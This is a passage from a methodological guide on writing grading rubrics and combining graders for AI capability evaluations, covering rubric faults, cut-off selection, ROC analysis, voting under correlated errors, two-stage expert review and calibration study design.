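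The fifth cause is vague or compound wording. Vague criteria lead graders to disagree with each other and to change their own verdicts when they grade the same answer again. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated and reworded grading to find such criteria. In its invented example, a user asks for a new column in one sheet of a workbook, and the rubric requires that "no other sheet is modified". One attempt restyles a header on another sheet, and the verdict depends on whether the grader counts that as a modification.

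A compound criterion implicitly requires the grader to recognise every part before giving the point. If it has two parts and a grader independently recognises each 90% of the time, a correct answer gets the point 81% of the time. A group of missed answers in which graders saw one part but not the other is a sign of this problem. Splitting the criterion reduces these errors only if the scoring rule gives credit for each part; otherwise it just shows where they occur.

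Criteria that describe faults also need careful wording. *LexRubric* (2026), a set of legal tasks, explains to its graders at length that "met" means the fault is present and the answer loses points, and that any good qualities mentioned in the criterion are there only to explain the fault. A grader who reads one of these criteria backwards will penalise the answers that don't have the fault. Listing faults separately under their own heading is safer.

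The last cause of missed cases is giving trivial items too many points. Suppose the decisive criterion is worth 4 points, six criteria about presentation are worth 1 point each, and the cut-off is 6. A terse answer with the decisive content and one presentation point gets 5 and fails, while a neat answer without the decisive content gets 6 and passes. The sign of this problem is that graders marked the decisive criterion as met in many of the missed cases. The fix is to make that criterion a condition for passing and to leave presentation out of the verdict, unless presentation is part of the capability.

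### The RIFT list of rubric failures

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, compiled a broader list of nine kinds of rubric failure, called RIFT. They began with 85 rubrics, some written by experts and some by language models. Three experts criticised the first batch without any categories in mind, and a language model sorted their comments into candidate failures. The experts revised the list and applied it to further batches, over four rounds in all, until they found no new kinds of failure in new rubrics.

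RIFT doesn't separate failures that cause misses from those that cause false alarms. The last column of the table shows this distinction, inferred from the definitions.

| Failure | What is wrong with the rubric | Likely error in a capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "clear" or "sufficient", with no explanation | either, depending on the grader |
| Ungrounded verification | "the totals are correct", without the correct totals | either, depending on the grader |
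| Non-atomic | one criterion bundles several requirements | misses |
| Missing criteria | nothing checks something the task requires | false alarms |
| Rigid | stricter or narrower than the task | misses |
| Redundant criteria | two criteria reward the same thing | either, because one error counts twice |
| Hackable | padding can earn full marks | false alarms |
| Misaligned | the rubric grades a different task | both |
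| Miscalibrated weighting | minor points outweigh the main requirement | both |

To reduce misses, an evaluator should therefore look first for rigid and bundled criteria. Adding missing criteria is worthwhile for other reasons, but it makes the rubric harder to pass.

The ninth failure, miscalibrated weighting, may be common. In 10 of the 48 expert-written rubrics where Aich and colleagues could compare weights with importance, the less essential criteria tended to get more weight. This figure is less reliable than it sounds, because a language model played the five "experts" who rated importance. Across 60 rubrics, an answer that failed only the lowest-weighted essential criterion kept 95% of the points on average.

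Evaluators can repeat this check with real specialists. Each specialist labels every criterion as essential or not, and the content validity ratio is

(number of "essential" votes − half the panel) / half the panel

With five specialists, a criterion scores 1 if all five call it essential, 0.6 if four do, 0.2 if three do, and below zero if two or fewer do. A required criterion with a negative score is likely to cause misses.

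Asking a language model to find the fault in a rubric works less well. Aich and colleagues damaged sound rubrics and asked a model to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time, but it classified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and missed the fault in all 60 rubrics with ungrounded criteria. A statistical classifier reached 75.0%, but it used measurements of how each damaged rubric differed from its sound original, and someone drafting a new rubric has no original to compare it with.

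### A drafting procedure

The following steps deal with the six causes roughly in the order in which they are cheapest to prevent.

1. Define the true case before writing any criteria. For the pH meter, the experts might write: "A beginner who followed this answer could calibrate the meter well enough to measure rainwater." Every criterion then has to help distinguish answers that fit this sentence from answers that don't. The definition also keeps experts and non-experts judging the same thing.

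2. Collect known positives that differ from each other. They should include terse answers and long ones, answers from several models, and some that specialists wrote specifically to take another route. If all the examples come from one source, the rubric will fit that source.

3. Draft the criteria from the task, then test them against the answers. A language model can propose a first list. Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MedDialogRubrics*, had models generate the questions a doctor must ask a patient and check that warning signs of serious illness were covered. Clinicians then reviewed and filtered the list.

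4. Have the experts name acceptable equivalents and decisive errors. A decisive error makes an answer negative whatever else it contains, such as calibrating with only one buffer. It should work as a veto, since a deduction of a few points can disappear among the others.

5. Attach examples at the boundary to each difficult criterion, one that just meets it and one that just fails, each with a sentence explaining why.

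6. Add a "cannot tell" option and say when to use it. The evaluator also needs a plan for those answers, such as sending them to an expert.

7. Pilot the rubric with the intended graders. Specialists fill gaps in a rubric from their own knowledge without noticing, so a pilot with specialists will hide any criterion that needs expertise.

8. Revise from the misses. The evaluator assigns each miss to a cause, repairs the criterion, and regrades the same answers, including negative ones, to see whether the repair has created false alarms. The final measurement then needs fresh answers.

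Experienced drafters disagree about when to look at sample answers (step 3). *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept its rubric writers from seeing any responses, so that the criteria would depend only on the task. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that some faults in a rubric show up only when people check it against differing attempts. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) took a middle course for 450 questions about online privacy and security. One expert drafted each rubric with two sample responses at hand, and a second expert checked it, often making extensive changes. Drafting the rubric first and reading sample answers afterwards keeps the criteria mostly dependent on the task and still exposes most of the faults that differing attempts reveal.

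The evidence for varied positives (step 2) comes mainly from Hasanbeig and colleagues, who had language models repair rubrics for 259 spreadsheet tasks. The models changed 30 rubrics when given a single attempt and 29 when given attempts from three model families, but only nine rubrics changed in both cases, so the varied attempts exposed different faults. AI reviewers examined 19 of the repairs that only the varied attempts had triggered, and judged 11 to be improvements and 4 to be harmful. Some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made, so an expert should confirm that each "known positive" is correct.

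One HelpBench rubric shows why a veto is safer than points for avoiding errors (step 4). It lists three statements to include, worth 13 points in total, and two false statements to avoid, worth 8 in total. An answer that said nothing would earn 8 of the 21 points, or 38%, for avoiding both false statements. An answer that made a dangerous mistake could also make up the lost points by being right about something else.

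Two sources are relevant to boundary examples (step 5). Nagl's review concludes that rubrics raise agreement between human graders most when the rubrics come with sample answers or training. Poličar and colleagues gave their model graders up to ten graded answers per question, chosen to cover different combinations of met and unmet criteria.

Poličar and colleagues also describe a compact version of the pilot (step 7). Teaching assistants and GPT-4o graded the same quarter of the answers, and the researchers inspected the mismatches. Most revisions clarified ambiguous criteria, and one round was usually enough. They warn that more rounds would fit the rubric to one grader and one sample of answers, which matters to an evaluator who expects to change autograders.

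Meiklejohn and colleagues asked their autograder to explain each verdict, and reworded the criteria when an explanation revealed a misreading. After these revisions, the autograder's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on factual criteria and at 0.78 on criteria about delivery, such as tone. These figures may be a little high, because the researchers kept revising until the correlation stopped improving. An autograder can also correlate highly with experts and still miss many true cases if it gives every answer slightly too few points.

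### One criterion, from poor to good

The third step in the pH meter rubric is to use a second buffer, such that the sample's pH falls between the two. A hurried chemist might write it like this:

> Calibrates the meter properly with fresh pH 7 and pH 4 buffers.

"Properly" is vague, and the sentence combines three requirements. Freshness already has its own criterion, so an answer that omits it loses two points. Requiring exact values also excludes other suitable buffers.

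A first revision might read "Uses a pH 4 buffer as the second buffer." A non-expert can apply that easily, but it is still rigid. The chemist then looks at why the second buffer matters, and writes:

> The answer has the user calibrate with at least two buffers, one more acidic than the rainwater and one less acidic. Rainwater usually has a pH of about 4.2 to 6, and lower numbers are more acidic. An answer meets this criterion if it uses buffers at pH 4 and 7, at pH 4.01 and 6.86, or at pH 4, 7 and 10, in any order, or if it says "one buffer on each side of the expected reading". It does not meet the criterion if it uses only one buffer, or uses buffers at pH 7 and 10, which are both less acidic than the rainwater. The grader marks "cannot tell" if the answer uses two buffers but gives no indication of their pH.

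Five invented answers show the difference. The grader in each case applies the wording literally.

| What the answer recommends | Chemist's verdict | Poor version | Good version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh buffers at pH 7 and 4 | met | met | met |
| Buffers at pH 6.86 and 4.01 | met | not met | met |
| Buffers at pH 4, 7 and 10 | met | not met | met |
| Fresh buffers at pH 7 and 10 | not met | not met | not met |
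| "The two buffers supplied with the meter" | depends on the meter | not met | cannot tell |

The poor version produces no false positives on these answers, so its specificity is perfect, but it misses two of the three answers that clearly meet the criterion. The good version is much longer but requires less of the answer. The added text only helps the grader decide.

### Rubrics written by people and by language models

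Having a language model write the whole rubric would eliminate the most expensive part of this work. RubricBench tests how well this works. Each of its 1,147 items has an instruction and two responses, and the grader must pick the response that people preferred. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Two people and the language model Gemini graded 100 randomly chosen items with both kinds of rubric.

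| Grader | Rubric written by people | Rubric written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

With 100 items, a score of 54% is indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Switching rubrics changed accuracy by about 30 points, compared with only 7 to 9 for switching graders. On the full benchmark, seven models gained 22 to 28 points when they used the human rubrics instead of their own.

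The generated rubrics omitted much of what the human writers considered essential, recovering only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. These percentages are approximate, because a model did the matching by a strict standard and a person agreed with it on 79% of a sample. Criteria that were both very strict and hardly necessary were also more common in the generated rubrics than in the human ones (13.7% against 8.4%).

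One case shows how this leads to misses. A user asked for code to translate every query from one database language into another, which is unrealistic. The human-written rubric required the response to say so and to state which queries it covered. The generated rubric instead required particular programming tools, as if full translation were possible. Under the generated rubric, the honest response failed and one that falsely claimed to handle every query passed.

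Choosing the better of two responses is a different task from deciding whether one response shows a capability, so these accuracies can't be used as estimates of sensitivity or specificity. No expert reviewed the generated rubrics before they were used, so the results are evidence against leaving the rubric entirely to a model, but not against having experts correct a model's draft, as Gong and colleagues did.

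Good rubrics still left some errors. In one case, a model marked a response as failing a requirement to supply complete code, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another, both responses failed a requirement, and the model chose between them by counting how many other items each had met. A rubric should therefore specify which criteria are binding, and a program should work out the final verdict instead of the grader.

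### How much detail helps

The good version of the buffer criterion is several times as long as the poor one, but the evidence is mixed on whether graders benefit from more detail.

In RubricBench, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 75.4% to 85.3% as the number of human-written criteria rose from two to eight. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) tested a seven-item rubric on four questions about mathematical proofs. Adding the rubric made a language model significantly more accurate at grading two of the questions and made little difference on the other two.

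Other studies found that more detailed rubrics did not help, or made grading worse. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), three of four language models graded essays about as well with a simplified rubric as with a detailed one, and the fourth did worse with the detailed one. The RAND pilot found that breaking an essay rubric into parts made autograders less accurate. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a five-point scale with some distinctions too fine even for experts to score accurately, so the model's developers used yes-or-no criteria instead. *WebDevJudge* (2025) notes that over-specific categories in generated rubrics can make grading more ambiguous.

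Hasanbeig and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of longer and shorter rubrics. A language model wrote the long rubrics from the task alone. The short ones came from the researchers' own method, which had access to the reference solution, so length wasn't the only difference. The long rubrics were 4.9 times as long and covered more of the required corrections (57% against 46%), but more of their criteria contradicted the reference solution (14.0% against 2.6%). They also graded less accurately, passing 42.6% of wrong spreadsheets against 29.5% and failing 2.6% of correct ones against none. The results fit the view that knowing the right answer improves a rubric more than adding criteria does.

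Much of the disagreement probably comes from treating two kinds of detail as one. Adding a required criterion gives graders another chance to fail a true case, while adding an example or accepted equivalent makes an existing criterion easier to apply. None of these studies separates the two, so this explanation is untested. Results from essay grading are also a poor guide to grading specialist material, because most graders already have some idea of good writing but far fewer know which buffers suit rainwater.

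A reasonable rule is to use few criteria and add guidance only where graders in the pilot make mistakes without it. Human graders will probably need more guidance than a language model that already knows the subject.

### When the checklist is not enough

In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, a randomized study from the Balearic Islands, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a list of criteria helps non-specialists. They asked 31 paediatricians to read the same ten electrocardiograms (ECGs), five of which showed signs of a risk of sudden cardiac death. They randomly assigned 17 of the doctors to use a ten-item checklist and 14 to read the ECGs in their usual way. Paediatric cardiologists provided the correct answers.

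Sensitivity was 72.5% with the checklist (95% confidence interval 61% to 82%) and 79.2% without it (68% to 88%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.33), and neither was the difference in specificity (83.3% with the checklist and 79.7% without). The results are compatible with the checklist lowering sensitivity by as much as about 20 points or raising it by as much as about 7. They don't show that the checklist did harm, but a large benefit is unlikely.

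The published numbers are not entirely consistent. Fourteen doctors each reading five at-risk ECGs would make 70 readings in total, and no whole number out of 70 gives 79.2%. The table of referrals to a cardiologist lists 155 decisions for this group, which made only 140 readings. The result is unremarkable enough that it probably doesn't depend on these discrepancies, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

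Some of the faults described above appear in the checklist. Ticking its first item means the heart's rhythm is normal in one respect, while ticking any of the other nine suggests disease. One of the five at-risk ECGs showed frequent premature ventricular contractions (extra heartbeats), which are not on the checklist. Several items also require a skilled measurement, such as the angle between two electrical axes, but the form has no instructions for making it.

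Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist may prevent omissions but not be enough for a reader who lacks expertise in the field. They also mention that their checklist was deliberately brief, so one with more instruction might have worked better. The results fit either explanation, so an evaluator can't assume that better wording will fix every criterion. If graders still miss a clearly worded criterion in the pilot, the evaluator should train them on examples of it or have a specialist grade it.

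## Setting the cut-off, combining graders and referring cases to experts

An evaluator can find more true cases by lowering the score at which an answer counts as positive, without retraining graders or rewriting criteria. The chemists in the pH meter example pass an answer at five points out of six, but the evaluator can use a lower cut-off for the non-experts' scores. If the non-experts tend to overlook criteria that an answer meets, many of the answers they score at four deserve a five.

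### Moving the cut-off

The table shows how the running example (2,000 answers, 100 of them true cases) might look at five cut-offs. The scores are invented, but the row for five points matches the grader used so far.

| Cut-off | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 20 | 80 | 6 | 20% | 99.7% |
| 5 points | 47 | 53 | 38 | 47% | 98% |
| 4 points | 75 | 25 | 152 | 75% | 92% |
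| 3 points | 90 | 10 | 418 | 90% | 78% |
| 2 points | 97 | 3 | 898 | 97% | 53% |

Lowering the cut-off from five points to four finds 28 more true cases and adds 114 false alarms. Lowering it again to three finds only 15 more true cases and adds another 266 false alarms.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve graphs such a table. It plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity), with one point for each cut-off. Strict cut-offs lie at the bottom left and lenient ones at the top right. The curve for a grader who guesses follows the diagonal between those corners, and the curve for a perfect grader reaches the top left. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen other item, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading.

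Changing the cut-off moves a grader to a different point on the ROC curve, while better training or a better rubric raises the curve. A sensitivity of 47% with a specificity of 98% is a single point, so evaluators can't tell from it whether the grader can't recognise true cases or just requires too much evidence before saying yes. A lower cut-off helps only in the second case. Evaluators should keep the scores as well as the verdicts, because they need the scores to draw the curve.

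### Choosing a cut-off from the costs

Suppose an answer with a given score has probability *p* of being a true case. Flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm) on average, and passing over it costs *p* × C(miss). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should flag any answer whose probability of being a true case exceeds a threshold of 1/21, or about 5%. In the invented scores, 20% of the answers with exactly four points are true cases (28 of 142), compared with 5.3% of those with three points (15 of 281) and 1.4% of those with two (7 of 487), so the evaluator should set the cut-off at three points. If a miss were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 17% and the best cut-off would be four points.

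Nobody can say exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but a rough ratio is often enough to choose a cut-off. If one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the misses and false alarms together are as bad as 618 false alarms at a cut-off of three, 652 at four and 1,098 at five. Choosing between three and four therefore matters much less than rejecting five. When a false alarm only takes up an expert's reading time, the ratio is the number of needless readings the evaluator would accept to find one more true case.

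These probabilities depend on prevalence, and calibration sets often contain far more true cases than the real data. If half of the calibration answers were true cases, the same grader's two-point answers would be true cases 22% of the time instead of 1.4%, and the evaluator would set the cut-off much too low. A version of the rule that allows for prevalence *P* is to flag a score when

share of true cases with that score / share of other items with that score > (C(false alarm) / C(miss)) × (1 − *P*) / *P*

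For answers that score three points, the left side is 15% / 14%, or 1.07, which is greater than the right side, 0.95, so the evaluator should flag them. For answers that score two points, the left side is only 0.28, so the evaluator should not flag them.

The evaluator should fix the cut-off before seeing the test data. With a cut-off of five, 4.25% of the same model's answers count as positive, compared with 11% at four and 25% at three. A company that chooses afterwards can pick a cut-off that keeps the figure below the limit it promised to respect. Even an honest evaluator who picks the cut-off that works best on the test answers will overestimate the grader's accuracy, because that cut-off will have done best partly by luck. If only 20 of the test answers are truly positive, grading one of them differently changes sensitivity by five percentage points.

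The same applies to rules for combining graders. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) recommends using a small set of trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

### Nurses screening for heart disease

Screening for rheumatic heart disease shows the effects of different cut-offs. The disease damages the heart's valves, so blood leaks backwards through them. The leak appears as a coloured jet on an ultrasound scan. Early antibiotics can slow the damage, but cardiologists are scarce where the disease is most common. Health programmes have therefore trained nurses and other non-experts to scan children with portable machines.

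*The Echocardiographic Diagnosis of Rheumatic Heart Disease* (Marangou, Rwebembera and colleagues, 2024) reports that most simplified rubrics for these screeners leave out valve shape because it is hard to teach. The screeners look for leaks, and some rubrics require the jet of leaking blood to have a minimum length.

*Focused cardiac ultrasound screening for rheumatic heart disease* (Engelman, Kado and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in Fiji in which seven nurses were trained for eight weeks and then scanned 2,004 schoolchildren. A paediatric cardiologist made the reference diagnosis from a separate, full scan. The area under the ROC curve was 0.89. When any leak counted as positive, the most generous cut-off, sensitivity was 84.2% (95% confidence interval 72.1% to 92.5%) and specificity was 85.6%.

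The table compares this with stricter limits. In the single-view study, which Marangou and colleagues review, nurses, Indigenous health workers and physicians scanned the heart from one angle. The Ugandan study is *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | What counts as positive | Sensitivity | Specificity |
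|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | any leak | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Fiji | mitral jet over 1 cm, or any aortic leak | 82.5% | 87.1% |
| Single view | any leak | 86.5% | 61.4% |
| Single view | mitral jet over 1 cm, or any aortic leak | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| Uganda | mitral jet of at least 1.5 cm (2 cm in heavier children), any aortic leak, or a narrowed mitral valve | 60.0% | 96.3% |

In Fiji, the 1 cm limit made little difference. The percentages are consistent with detecting 48 of 57 affected children without the limit and 47 with it, so using the limit meant missing one more child and avoiding about 30 false alarms.

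In the single-view study, it mattered much more. At those rates, among 1,000 children of whom 40 have the disease, the 1 cm limit avoids 168 false alarms but misses three more children with the disease. By the cost rule, the limit is worth using only if missing a child is less than about 55 times as bad as a needless referral.

The Ugandan nurses were far more experienced, having trained full time for two months and each done at least 25,000 scans before the study began. Rwebembera and colleagues had planned the study around a minimum acceptable sensitivity of 92%, but they estimated sensitivity at 60.0% (46.6% to 73.5%) after correcting for unflagged children whom no expert had examined.

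The strict limits probably account for part of this. Experts confirm a mitral leak using the same lengths, 1.5 or 2 cm, so a nurse who measures a jet slightly short can miss a case. In a companion paper from Fiji, *Screening for rheumatic heart disease*, the nurses' measurements were almost identical to a cardiologist's on average, but individual ones differed by up to about 0.65 cm in either direction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, nurses would measure a 2.2 cm jet as less than 2 cm about a quarter of the time. A non-expert's cut-off therefore needs to be more lenient than the expert's to allow for measurement error.

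The length limits can't explain all the misses. Of the 24 missed cases that the experts confirmed, 10 involved only the aortic valve, where the nurses were supposed to flag any leak. Twenty of the 24 were at the earliest stage of the disease and none was advanced, so the missed cases were less serious on average than cases overall.

Graders using the same rubric can also apply different cut-offs. Among the children whom experts examined, two of the four Ugandan nurses had sensitivities of 95% and 100%, with specificities of 81% and 77%. The other two had sensitivities of 71% and 67%, with specificities of 93% and 92%. This is the pattern to expect if the nurses were equally skilled but some applied a stricter cut-off. However, each nurse had scanned only 10 to 42 confirmed cases, and Rwebembera and colleagues warn that the differences may be due to chance.

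Under the generous rule of flagging any leak, the Ugandan programme would have referred about 4,400 of its roughly 11,000 children instead of about 500, assuming it matched the single-view study's accuracy. It would have found about 43 more cases, with about 90 needless referrals for each extra case. A district with one cardiologist can't handle that many referrals, but an evaluator often can if its experts can read an answer in five minutes.

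### Voting rules

An evaluator can also find more true cases by giving each answer to several graders. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) orders voting rules from restrictive to permissive by the share of voters who must agree. The table applies four rules to the running example. The graders err independently, each with a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 98%.

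| An answer counts as positive if | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers flagged | True cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only grader flags it | 47% | 98% | 85 | 53 |
| any of three graders flags it | 85% | 94% | 197 | 15 |
| at least two of three flag it | 46% | 99.9% | 48 | 54 |
| all three flag it | 10% | over 99.99% | 10 | 90 |

Majority voting, the usual choice, doesn't help here. Each grader finds fewer than half of the true cases (47%), so a majority of three would find even fewer (3 × 0.47² × 0.53 + 0.47³ = 0.455, or 45.5%). With nine graders, the majority's sensitivity would fall to 43%. The retina specialists who graded photographs for diabetic damage gained from a majority vote because each found about three quarters of the cases or more. For graders like the delirium nurses, a majority vote would mainly remove false alarms, which were already rare.

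If one flag is enough, a true case is lost only when all three graders miss it, which happens 15% of the time (0.53³). But any grader's false alarm also counts, so specificity falls to 94% (0.98³). Jain and colleagues' veto was a similarly permissive rule for finding faults, needing only four of 14 votes.

### When graders make the same mistakes

The 85% depends on graders missing different answers. If none of the three research assistants knows that pH 6.86 is a standard buffer, they may all fail the same correct answer. Several studies from 2026 measured how often panels of language models make the same mistakes, using the correlation between their errors (0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together). The correlation ρ determines how many independent votes a panel of *n* graders is worth:

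effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference. The models' errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.6 (1/ρ). All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were correct only 91% of the time. The same calculation gave human annotators 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets, so people's errors overlapped less.

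Hossain and colleagues tested language models on choosing the better of two responses. They used five smaller open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each with two different prompts. The errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten votes were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. Three of the strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were 92% accurate on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote was 93.3% accurate. On a second dataset, their majority vote was 68% accurate, lower than the models' average of 71%.

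Using models from different companies didn't help. Errors correlated about as strongly between companies' top models (0.42) as among three Google models (0.40). Combining strong and weak models worked better, because the correlation between a strong model's errors and a weak model's was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight models to six top models doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

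Asking the same model several times helps least. In Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, repeated votes by Qwen3 models had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one dataset. One vote by the smallest model was 46.3% accurate, a majority of three 47.5%, and a majority of five 48.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch also found small and inconsistent effects when they repeated the same model's grades of chatbot conversations. Accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points for one model and fell by 2.0 to 4.1 points for another.

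Effective votes measure how much information the average vote contains, so they don't show how many true cases a particular voting rule will find. Yang and colleagues use a beta-binomial model that can estimate this. It gives each item its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a distribution that spreads out as the correlation between votes rises. For panels made up of repeated votes by one model, the beta-binomial model predicted accuracy to within two percentage points, while predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by eight or nine.

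With *s* = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that all three graders in the running example miss a true case is

0.53 × (0.53*s* + 1) / (*s* + 1) × (0.53*s* + 2) / (*s* + 2)

The next table applies this model to the rule that one flag is enough. It assumes that errors are equally correlated for true cases and for other answers.

| Error correlation | Similar to | Sensitivity | True cases missed | Answers flagged |
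|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | independent graders | 85% | 15 | 197 |
| 0.2 | open-weight models, Hossain and colleagues | 77% | 23 | 170 |
| 0.4 | nine models, Kohli | 70% | 30 | 146 |
| 0.56 | three top models, Hossain and colleagues | 64% | 36 | 128 |
| 0.95 | one model asked repeatedly, Yang and colleagues | 49% | 51 | 90 |

At a correlation of 0.4, the three graders miss twice as many cases as independent graders would, but still far fewer than the 53 that one grader misses. The models in these studies did not grade dangerous capabilities with rubrics, so evaluators should measure the correlation for their own graders and task.

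No voting rule can correct an error that every grader makes. In *STRIVE* (2026), which tested language models as judges of plausibility, 11 judge configurations all disagreed with the human verdict on 5 of 30 items. If all the graders share errors like these, the evaluator needs a different kind of grader.

When errors are correlated, a difference between two models can also look more certain than it is. An evaluator with ten votes on each of 100 answers has 100 observations, not 1,000. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs and tested whether one side was significantly better. In 28% of the sets from one category, the difference was significant when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each pair once.

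### Two-stage grading

In two-stage grading, non-experts screen the answers generously and experts make the final decision on those that might be true cases. The World Heart Federation adopted this design in 2023, with one set of criteria for non-experts who screen and a stricter set for experts who confirm. For example, experts must see a mitral leak from two angles instead of one and measure the speed of the blood.

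The evaluator should send three kinds of answers to the experts:

- **Flagged answers**, which at least one grader scored at or above the screening cut-off.
- **Disputed answers**, which would reach the cut-off if every criterion that any grader marked as met counted. If three graders each award four points but for different criteria, all three miss a cut-off of five, although together they may have found all six steps.
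- **"Cannot tell" answers**, which would reach the cut-off if the unclear criteria turned out to be met. With a screening cut-off of four, an answer with three points and one "cannot tell" goes to an expert, while an answer with two points and one "cannot tell" does not.

Rao and Callison-Burch sensibly recommend human review when autograders disagree. But disagreement alone is not enough to identify the answers that need review, because all nine of Kohli's models got the same 51 items wrong.

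The experts should use the full rubric and their own pass mark, without seeing the first-stage scores. Their misses add to those of the non-experts. If the non-experts identify 85% of true cases in the first stage and a single expert recognises 80% of those, the final sensitivity is 68%.

Experts who read only the referred answers can't find cases that the first stage missed. The single-view heart study tested expert review of the non-experts' images before referral. Specificity rose from 61.4% to 77.1%, as expected, but sensitivity also rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.4%. This implies the experts also looked at images from children the non-experts had not flagged. Evaluators likewise need experts to read a sample of the unflagged answers.

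### What it costs, and when experts should grade everything

The research assistants in the RAND pilot needed about five minutes per answer. At that pace, three people would spend 500 hours grading 2,000 answers, and one expert would spend 16 hours on the 197 flagged ones. An expert who graded everything would need 167 hours. The two-stage design saves about 150 expert hours but uses 500 non-expert hours, so it is worthwhile only if an expert's hour costs more than 3.3 times as much as a non-expert's. If three experts have to judge every answer, the saving triples and the break-even ratio falls to about 1.1.

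One non-expert with a cut-off of four would be much cheaper, and in the invented scores would spend 167 hours, send 227 answers to the expert and miss 25 true cases instead of 15. Autograders reduce the first-stage cost to almost nothing, but they are more likely to make the same errors as each other. A mixed panel of one person and two dissimilar autograders is probably a good compromise, although none of the jury studies measured how strongly the errors of people and autograders correlate on rubric grading.

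After screening by three independent graders, the 1,803 unflagged answers still contain 15 true cases, or 0.8%. Under the cost rule, screening isn't worth the risk, and experts should read these answers too, if missing a true case is worse than about 120 needless readings. That threshold falls to 60 with an error correlation of 0.4, and it is 35 with a single grader.

If one dangerous answer would change the decision to release a model, a miss can easily outweigh that, and experts should grade every answer. If the decision depends on the share of answers that show the capability, one miss matters much less and screening is easier to justify.

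Experts should also grade everything when there are few answers. An expert can grade 200 answers in about 17 hours, and grading the calibration set needed to check the non-experts could take most of that time. Screening is also less useful when true cases are common. If 40% of the 2,000 answers showed the capability, three independent graders would send 752 to the experts and still leave 119 true cases among the other 1,248.

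## Measuring graders on a calibration set and correcting their scores

How an evaluator should choose a cut-off or a voting rule depends on the graders' sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator has to measure both in a calibration study, on answers like the ones the graders will see, and can also use them to correct the share of positive grades for the graders' errors.

### Designing the calibration study

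When 5% of answers are true cases, a random sample of 200 contains about 10 of them, far too few to measure sensitivity. The evaluator therefore adds true cases from elsewhere. Like the known positives used to draft a rubric, these can come from other models or from specialists. The model being evaluated can also produce some when given hints or several attempts. The expert panel has to confirm each added case.

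Medical researchers also use enriched samples when a condition is rare. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describe a study of hearing tests for children starting school. Because hearing loss was so uncommon, the study recruited children with confirmed loss separately from children without it. They warn that such samples are prone to spectrum bias, which arises when the cases in a study are easier or harder than those in ordinary use. They also note that the design can't directly provide predictive values. An enriched calibration set has the same limitation, and its accuracy and kappa don't carry over to the real data.

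To limit spectrum bias, the evaluator should include true cases of different kinds and difficulty and report sensitivity for each group. Suppose a grader finds 90% of the obvious true cases and 30% of the subtle ones. If three quarters of the true cases in the calibration set are obvious, the measured sensitivity is 75%. If only 28% of the true cases in the real data are obvious, the grader will find 47% of them. An evaluator who knows the sensitivity for each group can recalculate the average for a different mix. The negatives should also vary in difficulty, since a set of obvious negatives would make specificity look better than it is.

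Graders shouldn't know which answers belong to the calibration set or how many of those are true cases. A grader who notices that half the answers are good may start to grade more generously. The simplest precaution is to spread the calibration answers thinly through the ordinary work, in the same format. The proportion doesn't affect an autograder that grades each answer separately, but the autograder needs the same prompt and settings as in the real evaluation.

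The number of true cases determines how precise the measured sensitivity will be. For an expected sensitivity *s* and a margin of error *d*, the usual formula is

true cases needed = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / *d*²

| Expected sensitivity | True cases for ±10 points | True cases for ±5 points | Random answers for ±5 points at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 96 | 383 | 7,660 |
| 80% | 61 | 246 | 4,920 |
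| 95% | 18 | 73 | 1,460 |

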